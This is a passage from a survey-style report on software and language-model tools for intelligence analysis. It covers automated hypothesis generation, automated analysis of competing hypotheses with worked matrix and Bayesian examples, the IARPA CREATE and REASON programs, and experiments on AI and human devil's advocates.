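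HypoAgent improves hypotheses one at a time, keeps the best one it finds, and stops when the score is high enough. Two rivals that retrieve the same observations get the same score, so if an exercise and an attack both explain the three units, nothing in the scoring makes the system look for the second after finding the first. To get a different explanation of the same observations, the user has to ask for one. In scripted conversations with such requests, HypoAgent scored between 0.91 and 0.92.

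### Different accounts or different wording

A long list of hypotheses may contain few real alternatives. For one question about Venezuela, OPERA returned 14 hypotheses, and comparing their text descriptions reduced them to 2. The duplicates looked distinct in the graph because, for example, one extraction program labeled an event an attack and another labeled it a death. The ranking formula penalizes similarity, but differences like these can lower the measured similarity enough for a duplicate to be included.

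Comparing text has the opposite risk. In the COVID-19 phase, OPERA's language models grouped "hospitals" with "doctors" when they appeared in claims about who had lost protective equipment. That was reasonable for those claims, but near the border the same grouping could combine a report of a hospital's tents with a report of its surgeons, and those details distinguish a show from preparations for casualties.

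The final system also had to cut more than 30,000 extracted claims to about 150. It removed low-scoring and incomplete claims before it considered variety, and then ranked larger groups of similar claims higher. A claim that ten outlets copied could therefore outrank one from a single witness. Disagreement within a group about whether the claim was true also raised the group's rank, which helped disputed claims survive. Bisk and Chalupsky call their rules for diversity ad hoc and say they could not test them rigorously. They were unsure, for instance, whether to give a scarce place to a denial that lemon juice cures COVID or to a claim about a different treatment.

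For a commander, two accounts differ in substance if they call for different responses or predict different observations. A hypothesis that the enemy is exercising and one that it is attacking differ in this way, but two attack hypotheses that name different road junctions may not. HypoArena's criteria for breadth and distinctness are closer to this test than text similarity is, and Zhong and colleagues found that the strongest models offered explanations that were more distinct, not just more numerous. But each rating combines all the criteria, so a list can be rated highly without being varied.

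### Whether the true account is on the list

AIDA's tests compared hypotheses with narratives that LDC had found in the documents. If every document repeated the same false story, a system could match a narrative perfectly and still be wrong. NIST's *SM KBP 2019 Evaluation Plan V1.5* (2019) partly allowed for narratives that LDC had missed. LDC would examine submitted hypotheses that matched none of the prevailing theories and consider adding to its list of theories, but only after the official scoring.

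HypoArena's accident cases come from official investigations, which provide something closer to ground truth. Hypotheses drawn from the investigators' reports enter the contest as an anonymous competitor. They rated 1674 in that contest, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1722, so the judge preferred a model's explanations to those based on the completed investigation. This can happen because the judge looks for well-supported, useful hypotheses and doesn't check which one was right. A more direct test could use the same cases to count how often a model's list includes the cause that investigators eventually found.

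Li and colleagues' answer key comes closest to that count. Even in its better condition, GPT-4 missed 5 of the 15 hypotheses, and scoring hypotheses against the evidence later can't recover any that were left off the list.

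## Automating the analysis of competing hypotheses

Once analysts have a list of rival hypotheses, they have to weigh the evidence for and against each one. The best-known technique for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer described in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). To counter confirmation bias, the tendency to settle on a favorite explanation and then look for evidence that fits it, ACH has analysts score every item of evidence against every hypothesis and look for what counts against each. The procedure is a fixed series of steps built around a table, so it is well suited to software, and developers have begun to use LLMs for most of it.

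### Heuer's eight steps

1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove the items that don't help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up the ratings that count against each hypothesis. The one with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
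6. Check how far this result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the alternatives are.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusions.

Ratings usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ones count in step 5. A staff officer might rate the evidence about the brigade like this:

| | H1: exercise | H2: attack | H3: feint |
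|---|---|---|---|
| E1: massed vehicles | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| E2: field hospital moved forward | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| E3: unusually open radio traffic | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Inconsistency score | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The feint comes first, followed by the attack and the exercise. E1 has the same rating in every column, so step 4 removes it, leaving E2 and E3 as the diagnostic evidence. Heuer ignores the positive ratings because most evidence fits several hypotheses, so even many supporting items prove little. But this also discards information. The scores don't reflect that E3 fits a feint better than it fits an exercise.

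### The same evidence with probabilities

Bayes' rule does the same job with probabilities. For each hypothesis H,

P(H | E1, E2, E3) = P(H) × P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H) × P(E3 | H) ÷ C

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before this evidence arrived. P(E1 | H) is a likelihood, the probability of seeing E1 if H is true. Dividing by C, the sum of the products for all the hypotheses, again makes the results add up to 1. The numbers below are invented. The prior for an exercise is 0.6, on the assumption that most brigades that move toward borders are training.

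| | H1: exercise | H2: attack | H3: feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of E1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of E2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of E3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0324 | 0.0252 | 0.0432 |
| Posterior (product ÷ 0.1008) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

E1 leaves the probabilities of the three hypotheses unchanged. It multiplies each prior by 0.9, giving 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18, and dividing by their sum restores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A thousand photographs of parked trucks would also leave the probabilities unchanged if all three hypotheses predicted them equally well.

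E2 then raises the attack to 54% and leaves the other two at 23% each. After E3, the attack is the least likely of the three. A system that deleted every hypothesis below 25% when the hospital report came in would have deleted the feint, which ends up the most likely. Even at the end, the least likely hypothesis still has a one-in-four chance of being true, so the system should keep all three.

Both methods rank the feint first, but the matrix puts the attack second and Bayes' rule puts the exercise second. They differ because Bayes' rule uses a prior, while ACH has no step to account for how common exercises are. With equal priors, the posteriors would be 0.55 for the feint, 0.32 for the attack and 0.14 for the exercise, which is the same order as the matrix scores.

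### Experiments on analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH or any approach they liked. The analysts had 14 months' experience on average, and the ACH group had just taken a half-day course. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (its base rate) and how common 12 attributes were in each tribe. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% for the four tribes.

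The table gives the main results. The effect size, φ, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the ACH group showed the behavior more often and close to 0 when the groups hardly differed. Some totals are lower because not everyone's written work could show the behavior.

| | ACH | No ACH | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 0.48 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.60 |
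| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | −0.43 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 | −0.50 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | −0.42 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 | 0.03 |

ACH made the analysts more careful in some ways but no more accurate. Most also didn't follow it. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Organizations depart from the method too. Dhami and colleagues note that a British defense intelligence manual has analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. This is closer to Bayes' rule than ACH is, but Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods. With addition, a hypothesis that makes one item of evidence nearly impossible can still score well if it fits several others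 moderately well.

The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Their average error, measured against the Bayesian answer, was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, while random guessing would have scored 0.33. The group without ACH did better by 0.43 standard deviations, but a difference that size could easily be chance in a sample this small (p = 0.14). Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to add up to 100%, which a spreadsheet can do, cut the overall error by 35% and removed nearly all of the difference between the groups.

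ACH did make analysts much better at judging how useful each attribute was. In the ACH group, their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with true usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group (a difference of 1.59 standard deviations). But the analysts in the ACH group who judged usefulness better did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities.

Whitesmith (2020), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, also concludes that ACH training has no proven ability to mitigate bias. She tested the version that the UK Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's suspected weapons, and found no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Her study had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (0.5 standard deviations), so it could have missed a modest benefit. Dhami and colleagues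 review an earlier experiment with 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants with no analytic experience but not among those with some.

### The case for keeping the method

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but the experiments don't support "proven". The chapter also recommends ACH for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an audit trail, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. With the brigade matrix, a reviewer can object to a specific cell rather than only to the conclusion "attack likely". The audit trail is less valuable when the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as happened with 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH.

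Defenders can also object that the tribe task supplied all four hypotheses. Much of ACH's value may come from making people write down a third explanation when they had thought of only two, and this experiment could not detect that benefit. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a murky one. Their reply is fair for weighing evidence but not for listing hypotheses, which is a different skill.

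Heuer later argued that ACH helps teams to understand their disagreements and keep them from becoming personal. There is little evidence on teams. In one experiment, nine groups of three students used a collaborative form of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted and was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment doesn't show whether the method helped, but it suggests that a shared matrix can't replace having members who disagree.

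The best argument for automation is that most of the analysts applied their scoring rule inconsistently. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 people who applied it consistently chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who didn't. Five people are too few to prove much, but software applies a rule the same way every time. Dhami and colleagues suggest that decision-support tools could help with this.

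### From calculators to language models

The first programs left the judgment to people. In an early one that the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built with Heuer, the analyst listed the hypotheses, entered the evidence and rated each piece of evidence against each hypothesis. The program added up the scores and sorted the evidence by how well it distinguished between the hypotheses.

In 2005, Pope and Jøsang proposed a version of the analysis of competing hypotheses based on subjective logic, which separates ignorance from doubt. An opinion consists of belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. The resulting probability is b + a × u, where a is the base rate. Suppose the base rate of a feint is 0.2. An analyst who has seen very little evidence might hold b = 0.2, d = 0.1 and u = 0.7, while another who has seen a great deal might hold b = 0.34, d = 0.66 and u = 0.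 Both opinions give a probability of 0.34, but a staff deciding whether to drop the feint hypothesis should treat them differently because the first is based on very little evidence.

LLM tools go further and produce the contents of the table. Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, presented one for cybersecurity analysts. The user types in a question, and GPT-4 lists hypotheses, writes evidence for and against each one, and then scores the evidence. The blog post that accompanied *LLM SATs FTW* gives the scale as −5 to +5 and explains that a single prompt fails because the later queries depend on the earlier answers. The program totals the scores and exports a spreadsheet for the analyst to correct. Roberts tried it on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used piece of Linux software.

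Unlike ACH, the tool adds the positive scores to the negative ones, so a hypothesis can rank first on a lot of weak support. A more serious problem is that the tool takes only the question as input. The model supplies the evidence instead of raw reporting, and the analyst has to find out whether any source supports it.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by starting from documents. A language model first extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and rebuttals from a set of documents and links each to its source passage. When the analyst enters competing claims, the system retrieves relevant items and marks whether each one supports, attacks or is neutral toward each claim. It shows the result as an ACH matrix with the most diagnostic rows at the top. The analyst can override any mark or set an item aside to see what changes. The model can propose additions to the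 argument, but they enter it only when a person accepts them.

One demonstration compared the claims that the United States can and cannot close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The documents contained plenty of seemingly relevant material, but the matrix showed that little of it separated the claims, because both sides accept facts such as China's dominance and the lack of American refining capacity. The user recorded this as the main finding and listed milestones to watch, which amounts to Heuer's step 8. A summary of the same documents could easily have made the pessimistic claim look well supported.

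### Prototypes and tests

Both tools work, but neither has been shown to improve judgment. Roberts reports only his own experience. Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four professionals in guided sessions of about an hour, but did not measure whether anyone reached better conclusions. The four worked in consulting, product development, law and immunology, and none was an intelligence analyst. The lawyer pointed out that marking a ruling as "supporting" doesn't capture the fact that one from a high court outweighs any number from lower courts. This gap would matter in intelligence as well.

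Demonstrations on famous cases are even weaker evidence. *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference* (2026) gives an LLM reports of suspicious activity by Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers. The model assigned a probability of 72% to a plan to use an airliner as a weapon, 15% to reconnaissance for some other operation and 13% to an innocent explanation. It recommended checking whether his associates had similar partial flight training, and estimated that finding this would raise the leading hypothesis to about 91%. The format is useful because it names the rival hypotheses and identifies evidence that would distinguish them. But the prompt named Atta, and the model's training data would have included the outcome. An increase from 72% to 91% also implies that such training is about four times more likely under the leading hypothesis than under the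 others, and the example includes no data to support that ratio.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs can fill in individual cells. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) had ChatGPT 4 rate the consistency of pairs of propositions ten times each, and compared the median ratings with an expert's handmade ratings from 1992. It calls the model's performance "superhuman", and *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) repeats the claim that the model outperformed an expert. However, the comparison covers only one case and one expert, and for the largest disagreements the first paper relied on "introspection and common sense" to decide which rating was right. The comparison shows that the model's ratings are plausible but does not establish that they are accurate.

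HypoArena's comparison of models with and without structured techniques is the closest thing to a controlled test of the whole method. Zhong and colleagues found mixed effects, which were almost unrelated to how strong a model was without the techniques (a rank correlation of −0.10). But ACH was only one of the 12 techniques, each model chose which to use, and the test scored the hypotheses that models proposed, not how well they weighed evidence. No published experiment appears to compare an LLM using ACH alone with the same LLM answering freely.

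Such an experiment would not be difficult. It could start with the tribe task using new numbers, because Bayes' rule gives the right answer and the models could not have memorized it. A harder version would use old intelligence questions with obscure outcomes and give every condition the same reports. The Cipher Brief's tradecraft essay calls for community-wide standards on using AI to test alternative hypotheses. Without results like these, whoever writes the standards would have to guess which designs to approve.

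### Where an automated matrix can go wrong

A matrix doesn't show when a hypothesis is missing. If the feint had been left off the list, the same priors and likelihoods would give 56% for an exercise and 44% for an attack. The probabilities would still add up to 100%, as they do in a tracker that has pruned the correct hypothesis. A column for "something else" is a sensible reminder that the list may be incomplete, but nobody can estimate how likely a forward hospital would be under an explanation nobody has thought of.

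The second problem is that both the matrix and the simple form of Bayes' rule treat items of evidence as unrelated. A deceiver careful enough to move a hospital might also keep the radios quiet, as a real attacker would. Suppose the likelihood of open radio traffic is only 0.3, instead of 0.8, when the enemy is feinting and has moved a hospital. The probability of a feint then falls from 43% to 22%, and an exercise becomes the most likely explanation at 44%. No cell in the matrix can record this dependence, because it involves two rows. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) proposes a method with an explicit term for such interactions and a rule for when to commit to an account. It notes that ACH leaves both to the analyst's unaided judgment.

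Simple counts of evidence are misleading for a similar reason. In GroundWork's medical demonstration, 16 items supported the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and 4 opposed it. Twelve of the 16 came from four studies in mice, and the trial in patients had failed. GroundWork let the user see this by coloring items according to their source. A tool that reported only the totals would have favored the wrong claim. (Two reports with a single origin cause a worse version of this problem.)

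Ratings can also change with the wording of the evidence. A model given only "heavy radio traffic", as in the earlier example of a summary, might reasonably lower the likelihood of E3 under a feint from 0.8 to 0.4. That one change moves the feint from first place to last, at 27%, behind the exercise at 41% and the attack at 32%. Taking the median of ten ratings, as in the ChatGPT comparison, smooths out random variation but doesn't correct for a misleading phrase used in all ten runs. Software could carry out Heuer's step 6 more thoroughly than most people have time to, by rewording each item in several ways, rerunning the matrix and listing the cells that change the order.

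The last problem is that when one model fills in every cell, its mistaken associations can skew the whole comparison, even if the list is complete and the wording is good. Suppose the model has learned from news coverage to associate field hospitals with invasion, and it sets the likelihoods of E2 at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of an attack rises from 25% to 51%. The table still looks fair because every hypothesis has its column and the arithmetic is correct. If the model also writes the explanation of the matrix, it will probably justify the 0.9 with the same association, and running it again will probably reproduce the error.

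An ACH matrix from a single model is therefore one channel, just as a tracker with many hypotheses is. A second channel requires someone else to fill in the cells before seeing the model's ratings. For the brigade, an officer who knows how armies run exercises could write down the nine numbers in a few minutes. If she puts the hospital at 0.4 under H1 and the model puts it at 0.05, the staff know which estimate to debate.

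## IARPA's programs on machine help with analysts' reasoning

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has started two programs on using software to bring a second view into an analyst's work. CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) began in January 2017 and produced platforms on which groups reason together. REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) followed in 2023 to develop software that comments on one analyst's draft.

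### Four systems for groups

CREATE funded four university teams. The University of Melbourne's team developed its system, SWARM, in response to the way agencies usually write reports. One analyst or a small team writes a draft, and others suggest revisions. Pursuit's *Crowdsourcing security intelligence* describes the group as fixing on one document and one approach. In SWARM, members write their own reports, comment on and edit each other's, and rate them from 0 to 100. The draft with the highest average rating becomes the template for the final report. Van Gelder, one of the developers, told GCN (2017) that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement".

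One member could argue that the brigade will attack and another that it is feinting, and everyone would read both cases in full. But the group still submits only one report. If most members expect an attack and mark down drafts they disagree with, the group will submit an attack draft even if the feint draft is better argued.

Monash University's system, BARD, has the group build a Bayesian network, a diagram with a box for each uncertain fact and an arrow wherever one fact directly affects another. Each box has a table giving the fact's probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that point to it. When someone enters evidence, the software updates the probabilities of all the other facts.

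*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a training problem about a swimmer's drug test. One swimmer in a hundred cheats, and the test is positive for 2% of clean athletes and negative for 5% of cheats. One positive result raises the probability that she cheated from 1% to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. The probability falls to 49% when analysts learn that she was taking a prescribed medicine that can trigger a positive result. The medicine could have caused both positive results, so the second was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

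Unlike an ACH matrix, a network can record this kind of dependence. For the brigade, the group would draw an arrow from the hospital to the radio traffic.

BARD combines views through a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and revise their own. The work has six steps: exploring the problem, choosing the variables, drawing the arrows between them, setting the probabilities, testing scenarios and writing the report. At each step, members must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. Their first lists of hypotheses are therefore independent, but by the time they set probabilities they may have copied one another's variables and arrows. The group then adopts the highest-rated network, or a facilitator helps assemble a consensus.

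George Mason University's Co-Arg preserves more of each analyst's separate work. Team members first brainstorm hypotheses and informal arguments together, then each builds a formal argument and writes a report alone (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018, *Co-Arg*). A team can return as many reports as it has members. Boicu and colleagues call these reports only partially independent, because members spend 40% of their time working together.

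Their example, about a missing canister of radioactive cesium, shows what can happen in that 40%. The first member suggests that the canister was stolen, misplaced or lost. The second rejects "lost" and adds that a company project may be using it without having checked it out. The third agrees with both changes. By the time they separate, all three have the same list. The discussion added a useful hypothesis, but anything the group overlooked will probably be missing from all three reports.

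Co-Arg also warns a user whose preferred hypothesis has only favorable evidence, which is a useful prompt to look for contrary evidence. However, its arithmetic can overstate probabilities. When a conclusion needs several things to be true, the software gives the conclusion the probability of the least likely one. Suppose a sect can make chemical weapons only if it has the expertise, the materials and the money, and each is 65% likely. Co-Arg would rate the combination "likely" (55–70%). If the three are independent, the actual probability is 0.65³, or about 27%.

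The fourth system, Syracuse University's TRACE, gives analysts a flexible process and report templates instead of a fixed series of steps. IARPA planned to evaluate it with users working alone.

### Tests of the four systems

IARPA hired an independent team to compare the four systems with each other and with Google Docs. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that so many volunteers dropped out that the testers stopped early without any statistically useful data. Even with enough data, the test would have mixed the effects of the software with differences between the people using it, because volunteers chose which system to use for each problem. Most of the remaining evidence comes from each team's study of its own system.

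Korb and colleagues recruited 256 people, mainly through Monash University, and paid them in gift vouchers. They randomly assigned 198 to use BARD in 25 teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The participants worked on three problems over five weeks. One required reasoning about "explaining away", in which confirming one cause should lower the probability of another, and one required reasoning about evidence whose errors are related. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve all three problems.

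The table gives average scores, with the scores for the two parts of the longer problems added together. The effect size, Glass' Δ, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of people working alone.

| Problem | Points available | Working alone | BARD teams | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer (introductory) | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
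| Kernel error (explaining away) | 34 | 6.9 | 18.3 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack (related errors) | 38 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 1.4 |

These effects are very large, but they come from comparing teams with BARD to individuals without it. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people working alone will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A team with no special software could therefore achieve much of the advantage in the table by submitting its best member's report.

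Korb and colleagues had no control group of teams using Google Docs, though they think it highly unlikely that such teams would have outperformed BARD teams. They also cite *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, an experiment in which individuals using BARD alone outscored a control group by 0.8 standard deviations. So the software probably helps by itself, but less than the table suggests.

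About half the participants in both groups dropped out. The problems also supplied exact probabilities and were ideal for Bayesian networks, whereas an analyst assessing a brigade has to estimate the probabilities and think of the hypotheses. Even with these advantages, the BARD teams earned only 27% of the points on the problem with related errors, the difficulty most relevant to fusion. The score was low partly because points were given for explanations that people often leave out even when they understand them.

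SWARM's main test used professional analysts. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compared reports that groups of analysts wrote on the platform with reports they wrote using their organizations' normal tools. The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning, so a typical one would score above about 91% of those written with the normal tools. This result is more relevant to intelligence work than BARD's because both the participants and the comparison were closer to real practice.

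In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley (2021) compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a technique that had a fixed order of steps. In the subtitle, Stromer-Galley credits the flexible technique with "enhancing analytical reasoning". The design has an advantage over the tests of BARD and SWARM because the group using the fixed-order technique can show whether TRACE itself helps or whether any technique would.

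IARPA ended CREATE in February 2020, well short of its planned four and a half years. SWARM remained in use, and in April 2020 about 100 Australian researchers used it to write a report for their government on ways to relax COVID-19 restrictions.

### How reliably people score reasoning

The effects above are differences in scores for reasoning, so they depend on what the scores measure and whether raters agree. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested a simplified version of the form ODNI uses to check reports against Directive 203. Raters score eight criteria, including the analysis of alternatives, most of them on a scale from poor to excellent.

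In their first experiment, 41 graduate students rated 27 reports from an early trial of SWARM, with three raters for each report. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the scores contain no consistent information about the reports. When the researchers weighted some criteria more than others, agreement on the same ratings fell to zero.

In the second experiment, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on how to score a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the correlation with experienced evaluators' scores rose from 0.29 to 0.61. But the 95% confidence interval for agreement ran from −0.10 to 0.89, so the true value could still be zero. The researchers also used the 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement was likely to improve somewhat even without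 training.

The raters became more consistent about how well a report handled alternatives, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward analysts for preserving rival hypotheses. They still disagreed substantially about sources, logic and the accuracy of judgments. Marcoci and colleagues found that individual raters remained unreliable even after training, and concluded that no one should assess a report alone.

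BARD's markers had an easier task because they worked from lists of specific points. Korb and colleagues also disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group, and found no effect on the marks. But with such lists, a team would get no marks for a good explanation that the lists' writers had not thought of.

None of these scores measures whether the conclusions are true. Marcoci and colleagues say Directive 203 assumes that better reasoning produces more accurate judgments, and they leave that assumption for a later study. The tribe experiment is a reason for caution, because ACH improved several habits of reasoning without improving accuracy.

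### REASON and the automatic reviewer

In CREATE, analysts had to learn a platform and work in teams. According to the REASON solicitation, reproduced by HSToday, many structured techniques are not widely used because they take too much time. REASON is supposed to require no extra effort. An analyst writes a draft as usual and presses a button, and the software returns comments, much as a grammar checker does.

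The solicitation gives the software three tasks: finding relevant evidence, both supporting and contrary, that the draft leaves out; identifying strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning; and turning these findings into comments that the analyst can use or ignore. If the draft says that the brigade will probably attack, one comment might cite the newspaper notice of road closures that the analyst never read. Another might point out that armies also move hospitals forward in exercises.

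In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, program manager Steven Rieber gives a similar example, in which an analyst lowers her confidence after the software finds contrary evidence. In *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), IARPA cites Curveball, whose fabrications led to US claims about Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories, as the kind of failure it wants to avoid. In the same announcement, IARPA says REASON is meant to strengthen a report's conclusions. That could be harmful if a conclusion is wrong, because better support for "attack likely" would make the report more persuasive without making it more accurate.

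IARPA planned to work on the technology for nearly four years and to have an independent team test it. DefenseScoop reported two phases, of 24 and 18 months. GovConWire's *IARPA Army issue BAA on intelligence analysis report program* instead reported three phases, each with several rounds of testing on about 20 problems. Each problem pairs a draft report with the question it answers.

REASON has no known public results. IARPA's program page, *REASON*, listed no research teams, results or end date in February 2026. The lack of results doesn't mean that the program failed, because proposals were due in May 2023 and a program of nearly four years could easily run into 2027.

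Research outside the program gives some idea of how hard the second task is. *DREAM* (2026) compared automated scorers on AI-written research reports, some of which contained planted flaws such as circular arguments. One scorer marked the flawed reports down by only about 9% on average and often rated them above the sound ones. Another, designed to probe the reasoning, marked the flawed reports down by about 40%. A reviewer that responds mainly to fluent prose would therefore miss many of the weaknesses that REASON is supposed to find.

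*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) tests feedback on cybersecurity reports by planting defects in the reports. One kind of defect removes or blurs words such as "because" and "therefore", so that readers can no longer see how the conclusion follows from the observations. The researchers then check whether the feedback mentions the problem. This method would also suit rival hypotheses. Testers could delete every mention of a feint from a good assessment of the brigade and count how often the software flags the omission.

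### Whether one tool would make drafts more alike

If every analyst used the same review tool, each draft might improve while the drafts became less varied as a group. Suppose two analysts each overlook the feint in 30 cases out of 100, independently of each other. Both overlook it in 9. Now suppose a shared tool halves each analyst's misses to 15, but both miss the same 15 because its advice convinces them that a feint isn't worth mentioning in those cases. The number of cases in which nobody raises the feint has then risen from 9 to 15, even though each analyst misses it less often.

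These numbers are invented, and a tool that only added hypotheses would not have this effect. But REASON's comments on weak reasoning could also lead analysts to remove hypotheses. There is often little evidence that a move is a feint, for example, so that explanation is likely to draw the comment "poorly supported".

CREATE's studies provide some indirect evidence that suggestions change what people write, often for the better. In an experiment that Korb and colleagues describe, people who saw network diagrams attributed to other members of their group revised their own and improved them substantially. In Co-Arg's internal trials, some participants complained that whoever started first had framed the problem for everyone else. The developers responded by telling members to read the problem and think of hypotheses before looking at the team's work. REASON has a similar safeguard, since the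 analyst writes a draft before asking for comments, but every final report would still have passed through the same reviewer.

Rieber told DefenseScoop that IARPA likes to fund several different approaches to a problem. If agencies kept more than one of the resulting tools and gave them to different analysts, the tools would be less likely to miss the same problems, as long as they didn't all use the same underlying model. The decision about whether to keep several tools is more pressing because the CIA plans to introduce AI co-workers that will also check drafts.

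REASON's reported test format can't detect convergence among analysts, because each problem has only one draft. A better test would give the same reports to 20 analysts, let half of them use the tool, and count the different hypotheses in each group's final drafts. If the ten with the tool wrote better drafts but only one of them mentioned a feint, compared with four of the others, the agency could keep the tool and still require some analysts to work without it.

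## AI devil's advocates and debates between agents

An analyst can ignore REASON's comments, and many of those comments won't change the main conclusion. A stronger way to preserve a rival interpretation is to assign someone to argue for it. A devil's advocate is a person or AI agent assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. The Catholic Church created the role in the sixteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood, and intelligence agencies have experimented with it since the 1970s. An LLM can now write a case against any assessment in seconds. But experiments on people suggest that assigning someone to argue a position makes their argument weaker.

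### Assigned and authentic dissent

Early research on devil's advocacy was favorable. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar results for groups. Those that used a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to defend a counterproposal, did better than those that relied on expert advice without any conflict.

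The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, who believe the minority view they argue for. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All four favored a low award. The messages they read were prewritten. In one condition, the other three people all seemed to agree with the participant. In the other two, one of them seemed to argue for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases.

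After facing a sincere dissenter, participants wrote more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more believable advocate would do better. Participants either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew that she disagreed with the position she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with it. The third condition differed from authentic dissent only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role. After eight rounds of discussing a management problem, participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, when they had faced authentic dissent than when they had faced any of the three kinds of advocate. The three kinds of advocate had similar effects.

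Nemeth's explanation is that people can't persuade someone who is playing a part, so they don't engage with that person as they would with a real opponent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenger can free others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong.

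These results are compatible with Schwenk's, since an advocate may be better than no opposition and worse than a sincere dissenter. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions but didn't test whether anyone reached a correct answer. For an agency, the risk depends on what the AI advocate replaces. If nobody on the staff would have argued for a feint, an artificial argument for one may help. But the agency is worse off if an officer believes it is a feint and her colleagues decide that the software has already covered that view.

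### Israel's review unit

Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since it failed to foresee the war of October 1973. Kuperwasser (2007), who headed the research division whose work the unit criticized, describes it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. Experienced officers write papers that counter the division's assessments, and their memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. The unit also writes about drastic changes for the worse that the defense establishment considers unlikely. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with her own department. Analysts seldom do, and Kuperwasser thinks this may be because the official assessment already includes their views.

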